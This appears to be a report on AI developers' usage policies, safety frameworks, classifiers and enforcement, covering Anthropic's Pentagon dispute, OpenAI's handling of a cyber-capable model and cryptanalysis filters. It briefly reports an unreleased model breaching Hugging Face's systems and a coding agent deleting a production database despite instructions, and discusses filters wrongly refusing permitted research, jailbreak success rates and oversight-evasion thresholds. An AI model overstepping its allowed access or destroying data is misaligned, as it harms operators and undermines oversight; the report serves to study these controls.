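Anthropic has moved away from rules about sectors. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from any law enforcement application but made exceptions for US agencies to carry out tasks such as summarising documents or helping to find missing persons. Two years later the company conceded that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell what was allowed. The current policy states that it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry.

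A rule based on a customer's sector is crude but easy to apply, because a developer can usually find out whether a customer is, for example, a police force. A rule based on the user's purpose is fairer but much harder to enforce, because a nurse and a poisoner can type the same question. Developers therefore back up purpose rules with content filters in the most dangerous fields, and let vetted users apply for looser filters.

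### How Anthropic rewrote its rules on elections, surveillance and weapons

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, but the company has abandoned much of its original position on elections.

Suppose a city council candidate has a list of voters and wants Claude to write to cyclists about bike lanes and to shopkeepers about parking. In 2023, Anthropic barred businesses from using its products for any political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* later made explicit that nobody could use them to promote a particular candidate, party, issue or position. The 2025 revision dropped the blanket ban because users had complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The revision still prohibited targeting voters based on individual profiles, so the candidate's letters remained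 forbidden.

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that that prohibition has now ended too. The candidate may send the letters if they are truthful and don't conceal their source. Letters sent in bulk also must not conceal that AI produced them. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning.

The current rules focus on deception. The same letters break the policy if they appear to come from a residents' association that doesn't exist. So does building a network of supposedly unrelated websites to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems. Anthropic wrote this section after seeing state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Its rules already prohibited those activities, but the prohibitions were scattered across several sections.

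It is better for a usage policy to forbid deception than all campaigning, since most campaigning is an ordinary part of democracy. But tailoring messages to different groups can make deception harder to detect. If a candidate writes to cyclists promising a bike lane and to shopkeepers promising parking spaces on the same stretch of road, each letter looks innocent on its own. Someone would have to read both to notice that the promises conflict.

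Anthropic's surveillance rules have become more specific. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes the 2025 wording, which forbade tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. Under that wording, detectives who already held a year of someone's phone records could have argued that using Claude to work out whom that person met wasn't tracking. The new version covers a person's associations as well as their movements, and it applies to the analysis of data already collected. It also forbids building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance.

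The new text lists what is still allowed, including fraud checks that account holders have agreed to, anonymised analysis and journalism. Cornelißen thinks software companies that monitor employees now need a clear basis in consent or law for any feature that analyses an individual worker's messages.

Semafor reported, in a story summarised by Gizmodo, that federal agencies including the FBI and the Secret Service were unhappy with Anthropic's 2025 rules. One official objected that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their work. OpenAI at the time prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring", which arguably allowed any lawful monitoring. The two companies' rules are now closer, since OpenAI's current policy protects private information that people have not themselves authorised others to monitor, and requires approval for law enforcement use.

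Anthropic's 2023 policy forbade designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons and other systems meant to cause harm. Cornelißen notes that the 2026 text expressly includes arming drones, as well as software and components such as those for targeting and fire control. An engineer who asks Claude to speed up the code that helps a missile recognise its target now clearly breaks the rules, even though the request is not for a weapon in the everyday sense. Nearly identical code that helps a delivery drone recognise a doorstep is allowed. The ban applies even to an arms maker with all the necessary licences, unless the work falls under a government contract with different terms.

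### Who may resell access

Under OpenAI's new rule on direct access to its models, a website that sells access to a dozen developers' models through one account would need approval. A travel app that uses an OpenAI model to plan trips would not, because using a model to power an app's features is not enough alone to require approval.

A middleman makes the rest of the policy harder to apply. If 5,000 people reach the model through one reseller, OpenAI may see a single customer with widely varied interests. A person it has banned could come back through the reseller, and someone spreading a suspicious project over many requests would be harder to pick out. Approval lets OpenAI ask what the reseller knows about its users before they start sending requests.

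The boundary could still be hard to draw, because a general chatbot with its own name and logo is formally a product built on the model but gives its users nearly everything that direct access would. Anthropic instead bans resale through unauthorised means, such as a service that passes many people's requests through an ordinary consumer subscription.

### What researchers found when they compared policies

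Klyman's 2024 study compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type varied so widely between developers that Klyman expected trouble for businesses that build on several models, because one supplier could allow a product that another forbids. The study also found developers using their policies to keep out competitors and particular industries.

In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, also from 2024, Yi Zeng, Klyman and colleagues compared 16 company policies with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. They extracted 314 risk categories and arranged them in a hierarchy called AIR 2024, whose four main branches cover system operation, content safety, harm to society, and legal rights. They wanted to give model testers and policy writers a common vocabulary. If a policy forbids phishing and a test measures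 how much a model helps with phishing, both can be listed under the same category.

These counts are useful for finding gaps but are a poor measure of how strict a policy is. OpenAI's ban on "illicit activities, goods, or services" counts as one restriction but covers thousands of acts. A developer that replaced it with 20 examples would have a higher count without forbidding anything more.

Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has added rules on physical equipment and on manipulating the sources of AI answers, as well as a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. It has dropped the ban on campaigning and removed automated news content from its high-risk list. The fragmentation that worried Klyman persists, and a city council candidate who switched from Claude to ChatGPT would face different rules.

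### Who writes the rules

As Klyman observed, the developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. Customers can complain, and Anthropic's retreat on political content shows that complaints can work. The company also says it consults policymakers, experts and civil society groups. But neither the customers nor the groups consulted decide the policy, and the people a model might be used on, such as the rejected tenant, have no contract with the developer.

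The developer also decides whether someone has broken the rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to restrict an account if it learned of a violation. Rijo points out that Anthropic may now act if it suspects one, although it has added warnings and limits to its possible responses. OpenAI lets users appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI.

Letting companies write their own usage policies has some advantages. A company can respond to a new kind of scam within weeks, and customers who dislike its rules can try a competitor. Customers have less choice, though, if only a few companies make the best models.

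Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit the harm. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of allowing foreign intelligence analysis while keeping the bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking. When deciding, the company considers an agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has.

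As of late 2025, Anthropic offered these exceptions only for models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of its frontier safety framework. An agency's terms could therefore depend on how dangerous the model had proved in testing. OpenAI limits each of its exceptions to an approved partner, use and set of conditions. Readers of either company's public policy can't tell what a particular agency is allowed to do.

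### The dispute with the US Defense Department

In 2026, a dispute over who decides what usage policies forbid went to court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but that its contracts with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, still ruled out two uses of the model, spying on Americans en masse and "lethal autonomous warfare".

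In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth's reason, that soldiers would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

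Anthropic sued and called the government's actions an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the designation, which the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, put a $200 million contract at risk.

The department has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but none of them chose Anthropic to set limits on the armed forces. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency without calling the supplier. But "lawful" may be a weak limit where the law predates the technology. A rule written when no agency had enough clerks to analyse everyone's records may not restrain an agency that can do it with a model. A company is also ordinarily free to decline work it thinks dangerous.

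The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to order other companies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

The courts have split, partly because the government used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March. The department remained free to choose other suppliers, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic again and made the block permanent, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process beforehand. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the penalties rested "principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".

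Anthropic was meanwhile challenging a separate designation in Washington, D.C. (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The appeals court there had refused in April to suspend it. A week after Lin's August ruling, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026).

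On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, despite Anthropic's victory in California. It relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies keep risky products out of their supply chains. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems, or in those its contractors run for it, posed a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was weighing its options.

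Neither ruling forces Anthropic to drop its two limits. But the limits apply only to customers who use Claude, and the military can use another company's model. OpenAI's current policy also restricts mass domestic surveillance and requires its national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force. This requirement is less definite than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because OpenAI and the customer still have to agree on how much human judgement is enough.

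## How do test results change access, safeguards and rules?

Developers write frontier safety frameworks to decide in advance how they will respond to dangerous test results. The developer compares each result with a capability threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, the developer builds safeguards, attacks them to see whether they work, and decides who gets the model and on what terms. Each step requires judgements, and the developer makes nearly all of them.

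### From a test result to a release

OpenAI went through the whole procedure with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A model that can break into well-defended networks could do so from inside the company, without any malicious customer. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had just breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

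On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI slowed the model's development and began monitoring all use of it with tools inside the company.

The precautions delayed training and required extra computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the work.

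By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In one assessment, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more reliably, made it more cautious with accounts that looked risky, and retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. It judged these safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

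The release came only 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had already strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it released its first model rated High. Outsiders can't tell from the timetable whether the safeguards were excellent or the standard was low. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and the company decides what is sufficient.

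### How the three frameworks differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow the same broad sequence as OpenAI's framework. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 version and Google's April 2026 version with the OpenAI framework that governed Astra's release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for hacking ability | High and Critical | None | One critical level |
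| Main requirement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Strong protections against chemical and biological misuse, and a public report on overall risk every three to six months | Safeguards, tests of those safeguards and a written argument for safety before outside release |
| Who decides | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards | The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

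Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model is unlikely to pass the critical level unnoticed between two full assessments. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely and prepares a response. In April, Google added a lower set of levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these covers models that are good enough at evading oversight to undermine human control.

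Anthropic's four thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, but Anthropic still filters hacking requests and vets security professionals who want fewer restrictions. A developer can therefore respond to a test result without a threshold for it. But without a threshold, outsiders can't predict what result would trigger a response, or show that the developer broke a promise if it doesn't respond.

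The frameworks also differ on unreleased models. Google requires its misuse safeguards only for external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by its own staff. OpenAI has a stricter rule for Critical models, and the Hugging Face breach illustrates the reason for it.

Google and Anthropic both allow arguments based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. Under Google's framework, reviewers may consider whether a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards. But if two companies each cite the other's weak safeguards, neither has to improve its own. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve any risk report in which a marginal risk argument plays a major role.

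### What a developer can do with a dangerous model

The mildest response is to release the model to everyone and filter requests on the dangerous subject. Most customers notice nothing, but the filters block some legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If a business is using the model through its own software, the task stops.

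A developer can also give a model to selected partners first. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026. In the autumn, Google similarly gave cybersecurity defenders early access to two of its models, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026).

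Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it. Suppose a software company uses the new model to find 200 flaws in its software but repairs only 50 before the general release. Attackers can then use the same model to look for the other 150. The head start also ends early if a rival AI developer releases an equally capable model to everyone.

Delaying a release gives a developer time to improve its safeguards. Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This rightly ties release to a safeguard rather than a date. But unless Anthropic publishes the standard the filters must meet, nobody else can tell whether the pause ended because they met it.

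Finally, a developer can decide not to release a model. This removes the risk from customers, but someone could still steal the model, staff could misuse it, or it could act without authorisation. An unreleased model can also produce dangerous knowledge, as the cryptography case below shows.

### Verified access

A verified access programme is for people whose legitimate work looks like misuse. A security consultant may have a client's permission to attack its network, but a filter can't verify this and may block the requests. Anthropic acknowledges that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

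The consultant can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and a biologist with the same problem can apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved users get adjusted filters, but the usage policy still applies to them. The consultant would violate it by using the extra access to attack a company without its consent.

OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak Blue. OpenAI planned to use it to widen access to Astra's advanced abilities after the first testers had tried them. OpenAI used this looser access when it measured some of Astra's published scores for attacking software, so an ordinary customer should get less help than those scores suggest. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes Google's Fairwind Program, a trusted access scheme.

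Developers have to decide whom to trust. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to vet applicants on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their proposed work, according to its framework's revision log (Anthropic, 2026). It intended the vetting to compensate for the weaker filters.

Suppose a developer vets 100,000 people who want advanced help with hacking, and 1,000 of them (1%) are criminals. If it admits 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the criminals, 79,200 honest users and 50 criminals get in, and 19,800 honest people are turned away. The criminals' share falls from 1% to about 0.06%. But those 50 now have looser filters than the general public, so the developer still has to watch verified accounts.

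The main objection to verification is that the people it turns away are unlikely to be a random sample. A bank's security team can supply a company email address, a contract and the name of a lawyer. A self-employed researcher who finds flaws for rewards may have none of these, even if they find more flaws than the bank's team. Over time, large institutions could have much better tools than the independent researchers who check their work.

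Developers can reply that millions of people depend on software run by large organisations, so helping those organisations first protects the most people. An institution is also easier to hold responsible if someone abuses its access. These are good reasons for a head start of a few weeks but weaker ones for a permanent difference, especially since a developer could accept other evidence of good faith, such as a record of reporting flaws responsibly. Publishing the rejection rates for individuals and for companies would show how serious the problem is.

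Letting an outside body decide who gets access wouldn't necessarily help researchers who work alone. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body define tiers of access, because developers who assign their own tiers act quickly but without independent verification. Students and the public would get free use of deliberately limited models, while researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones. But the most capable models would be reserved for "vetted organizations and purposes", so someone without an organisation could still have trouble getting access to them.

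### The cryptography case

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates using mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in some cryptographic methods. Anthropic responded to its models' discoveries very differently in July and December.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

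The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was excellent because the world is replacing its old cryptography with new "post-quantum" methods, so this is the best moment to discover which of the new ones are weak. He said this would not hold if AI could defeat all the hard problems that cryptography could rely on.

The later discoveries were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, so Green's exception has not occurred.

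The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer and publishes the details after the repair. That doesn't work well when the flaw is in the mathematics of a cryptographic method, because no single manufacturer can repair it and replacing the method everywhere takes years. Announcing that a weakness exists gives defenders a reason to hurry, but publishing the details of the attack would mostly help attackers, since defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing how it works.

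On 8 December, Anthropic changed its filters and its usage policy together, because restricting the findings wouldn't stop a customer from using a released model to rediscover them. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the policy now forbids using Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems it depends on. New filters on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce the ban.

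Both the filter and the new rule were necessary. The earlier policy forbade breaking into other people's systems, but it didn't cover a mathematician looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, so a filter alone would have blocked work that the policy allowed. Without the filter, Anthropic would have had to rely on customers' honesty. The new rule took effect the day Anthropic announced it, whereas customers had about a month's notice of the previous revision.

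Members of the Cyber Verification Program get no exemption. This makes sense, because they usually justify an attack on a system by pointing to its owner's consent, and no single person or company can consent to an attack on a cipher that protects much of the internet. Vetting researchers also does little to stop an honest researcher's discovery from leaking.

Anthropic expects the filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of Opus sessions, or six in every 100,000. That is a share of all sessions, including those spent writing emails or fixing spreadsheets, so the share among researchers could be much higher. If one session in 10,000 concerned research in cryptography or related mathematics, and all the affected sessions came from that group, the filters could affect up to 60% of the group's sessions. Anthropic warns that the filters may block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography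 and research in number theory and computational complexity. Its estimate doesn't separate these mistakes from correct blocks, and it covers only Opus, although the filters also run on Fable and Mythos.

The filters also cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements, so an outside researcher who tried to repeat the July work on HAWK with Claude would probably be blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that trust in a cryptographic system comes from its surviving repeated attempts to break it, and they intend to keep making such attempts. If their customers can't, fewer people will check the new methods before everyone depends on them. The restriction does have a real purpose, because someone who found a flaw might sell it instead of publishing it. But it is much easier to justify for the old algorithms, which defenders already know they must replace, than for the new ones.

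### From observed misuse to new rules and tests

Developers also learn from how people use a model after release. Anthropic cited its enforcement priorities as one reason for its August 2025 policy update, which addressed hacking and the use of agents. It published a threat report in September 2026, and in October it announced a new policy section on deceptive campaigns, which it based on misuse it had seen.

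The new section makes enforcement easier because hiding a common source is now a violation in itself. If a reviewer finds 40 local news sites that share an owner but are presented as independent, the reviewer can act once the connection is clear, without proving that any particular article is false. The section also gives testers a specific behavior to measure. For example, they could ask a model to rewrite one press release in the voices of ten unrelated newspapers and count how often it complies.

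OpenAI used the Hugging Face breach to design the test in which Astra left a forbidden server alone. It also later tested the safeguards that its customers' models had at the time of the breach, and believes they would have prevented it. The problem was that OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training and test run in which a model used tools, so the main remedy was to extend its existing protections.

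Under its framework, Google may consider how often people have tried to misuse models with similar abilities when it assesses a model's remaining risk. Frequent attempts mean the safeguards must be stronger. Incident reports can also lead Google to revise the safety argument for a model already on the market. This method is useful against fraudsters and hackers, who try constantly, but a record of zero incidents is little help in judging how strong the safeguards need to be against an attack nobody has attempted yet.

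### Can developers move their own thresholds?

A developer that can rewrite its framework can also relax a rule just when the rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's framework is the best evidence for this worry. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

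Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. It now commits to delay when it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, and that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like". A company that finds its thresholds hard to apply has a good reason to rewrite them, but an outsider can't tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic acted for that reason or simply to avoid a pause.

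Anthropic's main reply is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument about competitors is serious, but any developer could use it to justify almost any release. Developers would be most tempted to use it when competition is fiercest, which is also when a promise to pause would matter most.

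Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports, and Google's new lower levels require Google to act earlier. Anthropic's board must approve each change to its framework after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes each change. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its decisions were right.

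Google gives less detail about who is in charge. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomed the new levels but objected that Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when its internal teams disagree.

Forbidding developers to change their thresholds would not work. Astra has reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so no threshold remains to trigger stronger safeguards for a more dangerous successor. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework to reflect the abilities of future models. OpenAI will decide whether the revision makes the rules stricter or looser.

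## How are the rules enforced once a model is in use?

Developers enforce their usage policies with a series of checks. Automatic checks need little enough computing power to run on nearly every message. Human reviewers look only at the small share of messages that these checks flag, and developers report very few of those cases to the police. The later checks use more information, but they may happen after the user has already got what they wanted.

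### What each stage can see

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to get into a house without setting off the alarm. The model may treat him as a homeowner who has forgotten his code. He then adds that his ex-wife lives there, she doesn't know he has the address, and he wants to be inside when she gets home.

The model should now refuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to withhold instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about it. But the man can open a new chat and ask again without mentioning his ex-wife.

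A separate classifier checks the exchange and can block an answer that the model would have given. The classifier doesn't help much if the new chat mentions only an alarm. Other automated systems look at the account over time and could connect today's question about the alarm with one from last week about finding someone's new address.

If those systems flag the account, a trained reviewer reads the messages in context, including earlier patterns of behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, penalise the user, or pass it to investigators who use structured criteria to assess the danger. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

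| Stage | What it can draw on | What can happen | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | The model declines or suggests help | What the user said elsewhere |
| Real-time classifier | The request and the answer in progress | The system blocks the answer | A bad purpose behind ordinary words |
| Account monitoring | Weeks of activity, and links between accounts | The system flags the account | Activity on other companies' services |
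| Human review | The flagged messages and their context | Staff dismiss, warn, ban or escalate | Anything the system didn't flag |
| Appeal | The user's explanation | Staff reverse the penalty | Whether the explanation is true |
| Police referral | Witnesses, records and a visit to the home | Officers investigate or arrest | Context that the developer didn't send |

Developers can test refusals before release. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Both models did worse in longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, where Opus 4.7 scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%.

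Account monitoring matters most against organised groups. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that presented Russia favourably. On its own, a request to polish one paragraph of that index would look like ordinary office work.

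Nearly all these checks are probabilistic. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls enforcement "soft" when it relies on a machine learning model, because nothing guarantees that it will work. "Hard" enforcement applies a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words. OpenAI uses some fixed checks, including hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. But no fixed rule can identify hateful speech in general, let alone a hateful purpose, so developers have to use soft enforcement for most of a usage policy.

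### How classifiers work and what they cost

A classifier gives each text a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The developer chooses a cut-off and blocks every text that scores above it. A lower cut-off catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate requests from people such as chemistry students, crime novelists and nurses.

Developers need many examples of both forbidden and permitted text to train a classifier. Anthropic builds its "constitutional classifiers" from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. A model generates examples from the list, then translates and disguises them so that the classifier learns to recognize more than a few suspicious phrases.

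In early 2025, Anthropic published figures for the first version of its classifiers, which it built mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Machine-written jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% of the time against one with the classifiers. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

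A newer version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, cut wrongful refusals to about 0.05% and the extra computing to about 1%. To save computing, it runs a very lightweight check on the model's internal activity in every exchange and uses a larger classifier only on the suspicious ones.

The progress on cost matters because developers will be tempted to use an expensive classifier sparingly. OpenAI's heavy monitoring of Astra inside the company, for example, would be hard to sustain for every customer. A wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% is much better than before, but it still amounts to 500,000 mistakes in a billion requests. The 4.4% is an average over one set of prompts, so a skilled attacker who keeps trying may do better.

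### Why most alarms are false

In a hypothetical set of 100 million conversations, 1,000 break a particular rule. A detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. These rates are close to those Anthropic has published.

| | Real violations | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
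| After a second check that keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

The detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent conversations, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because innocent conversations outnumber violations by about 100,000 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

The second check shortens the list of flags enough to make human review practical. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the detector's list takes about 8,400 hours, or four people working full time for a year. The shorter list takes one person about four weeks. However, the second check misses another 95 violations, on top of the 50 that the detector missed.

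Even on the shorter list, more than half of the people have done nothing wrong. A developer that banned them all automatically would punish about 1,000 innocent users to stop 855 guilty ones. That error rate might be acceptable if the penalty were a blocked answer, but not if it were a permanent ban or a visit from the police.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both misclassify crime fiction as planning a crime, the second check will keep far more than 1% of the false alarms. A human reviewer can help by looking at something the software didn't weigh properly, such as the novel's 12 earlier chapters.

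### Warnings, bans and appeals

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and restrictions on sharing as penalties, in addition to bans. The company considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

OpenAI may now temporarily suspend an account after ChatGPT has ended several conversations because the user seems fixated on violence, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). This is sensible when the company can't be sure the user is dangerous, since an innocent user gets the account back.

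Anthropic now allows itself to act when it suspects a violation, instead of waiting until it learns of one. In the example above, it could reasonably suspect all 1,855 users on the shorter list, but it would learn of a violation only after someone had looked into the case.

A developer has good reason to act on suspicion when harm can happen quickly. If an agent seems to be breaking into a hospital's network, the developer shouldn't leave it running while a reviewer makes certain. But a mistake hurts the customer. A small company whose product runs on Claude could lose its service overnight because its software resembles an attacker's. Suspicion is therefore a much better reason to slow or pause an account than to close it permanently, and the warnings and limits that Anthropic added at the same time let it respond without closing the account.

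Appeals are supposed to correct the remaining mistakes. A user can write to OpenAI and supply more information, and if the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the penalty. However, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify the user with details and reasons. A novelist told only that she broke a rule on violence would have to guess which passage caused the ban before she could explain that it was fiction.

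The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful bans. Many innocent people will switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and some fraudsters will appeal with an invented story. A developer could learn more by giving a random sample of its bans to independent reviewers, without telling them what the first reviewer decided. However, more people would then see users' conversations.

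### Business customers, resellers and deleted data

The later stages work best when the developer knows who is typing and keeps the conversation. Neither may be true of business customers.

If a travel company builds an assistant on a developer's model, the developer may see one account that sends requests from 50,000 travellers. The developer can block a single dangerous answer, but banning the account to stop one traveller would cut off the other 49,999. The travel company is in a better position to deal with the offender because it has that person's name and payment card details. It can also attach an anonymous code for each traveller to its requests so that the developer can tell them apart.

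When a cloud provider resells the model, another party is involved in enforcement. The provider may hold the contract, the billing records and the logs. The developer has still trained the model to refuse some requests, but may depend on the provider to monitor accounts and report what it finds.

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may insist that the developer not keep their data. Refusals and real-time classifiers still work, because they need the text only while the model is answering, but account monitoring is mostly ineffective without earlier messages to compare. If a classifier raises an alarm, the reviewer may have only a score and a time, without the messages themselves. These terms protect patients and legal clients, but they would also help a careful criminal hide misuse, so developers have good reason to vet the customers who ask for them.

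Businesses can make up for some of this with their own controls. Baracaldo criticises what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a company writes a rule into the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow it. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. If the company had denied the agent permission to delete data, the deletion would have failed whatever the model did. A bank can enforce a limit on transfers in the same way, though a developer can't enforce a rule against harassment like this.

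### The Tumbler Ridge case

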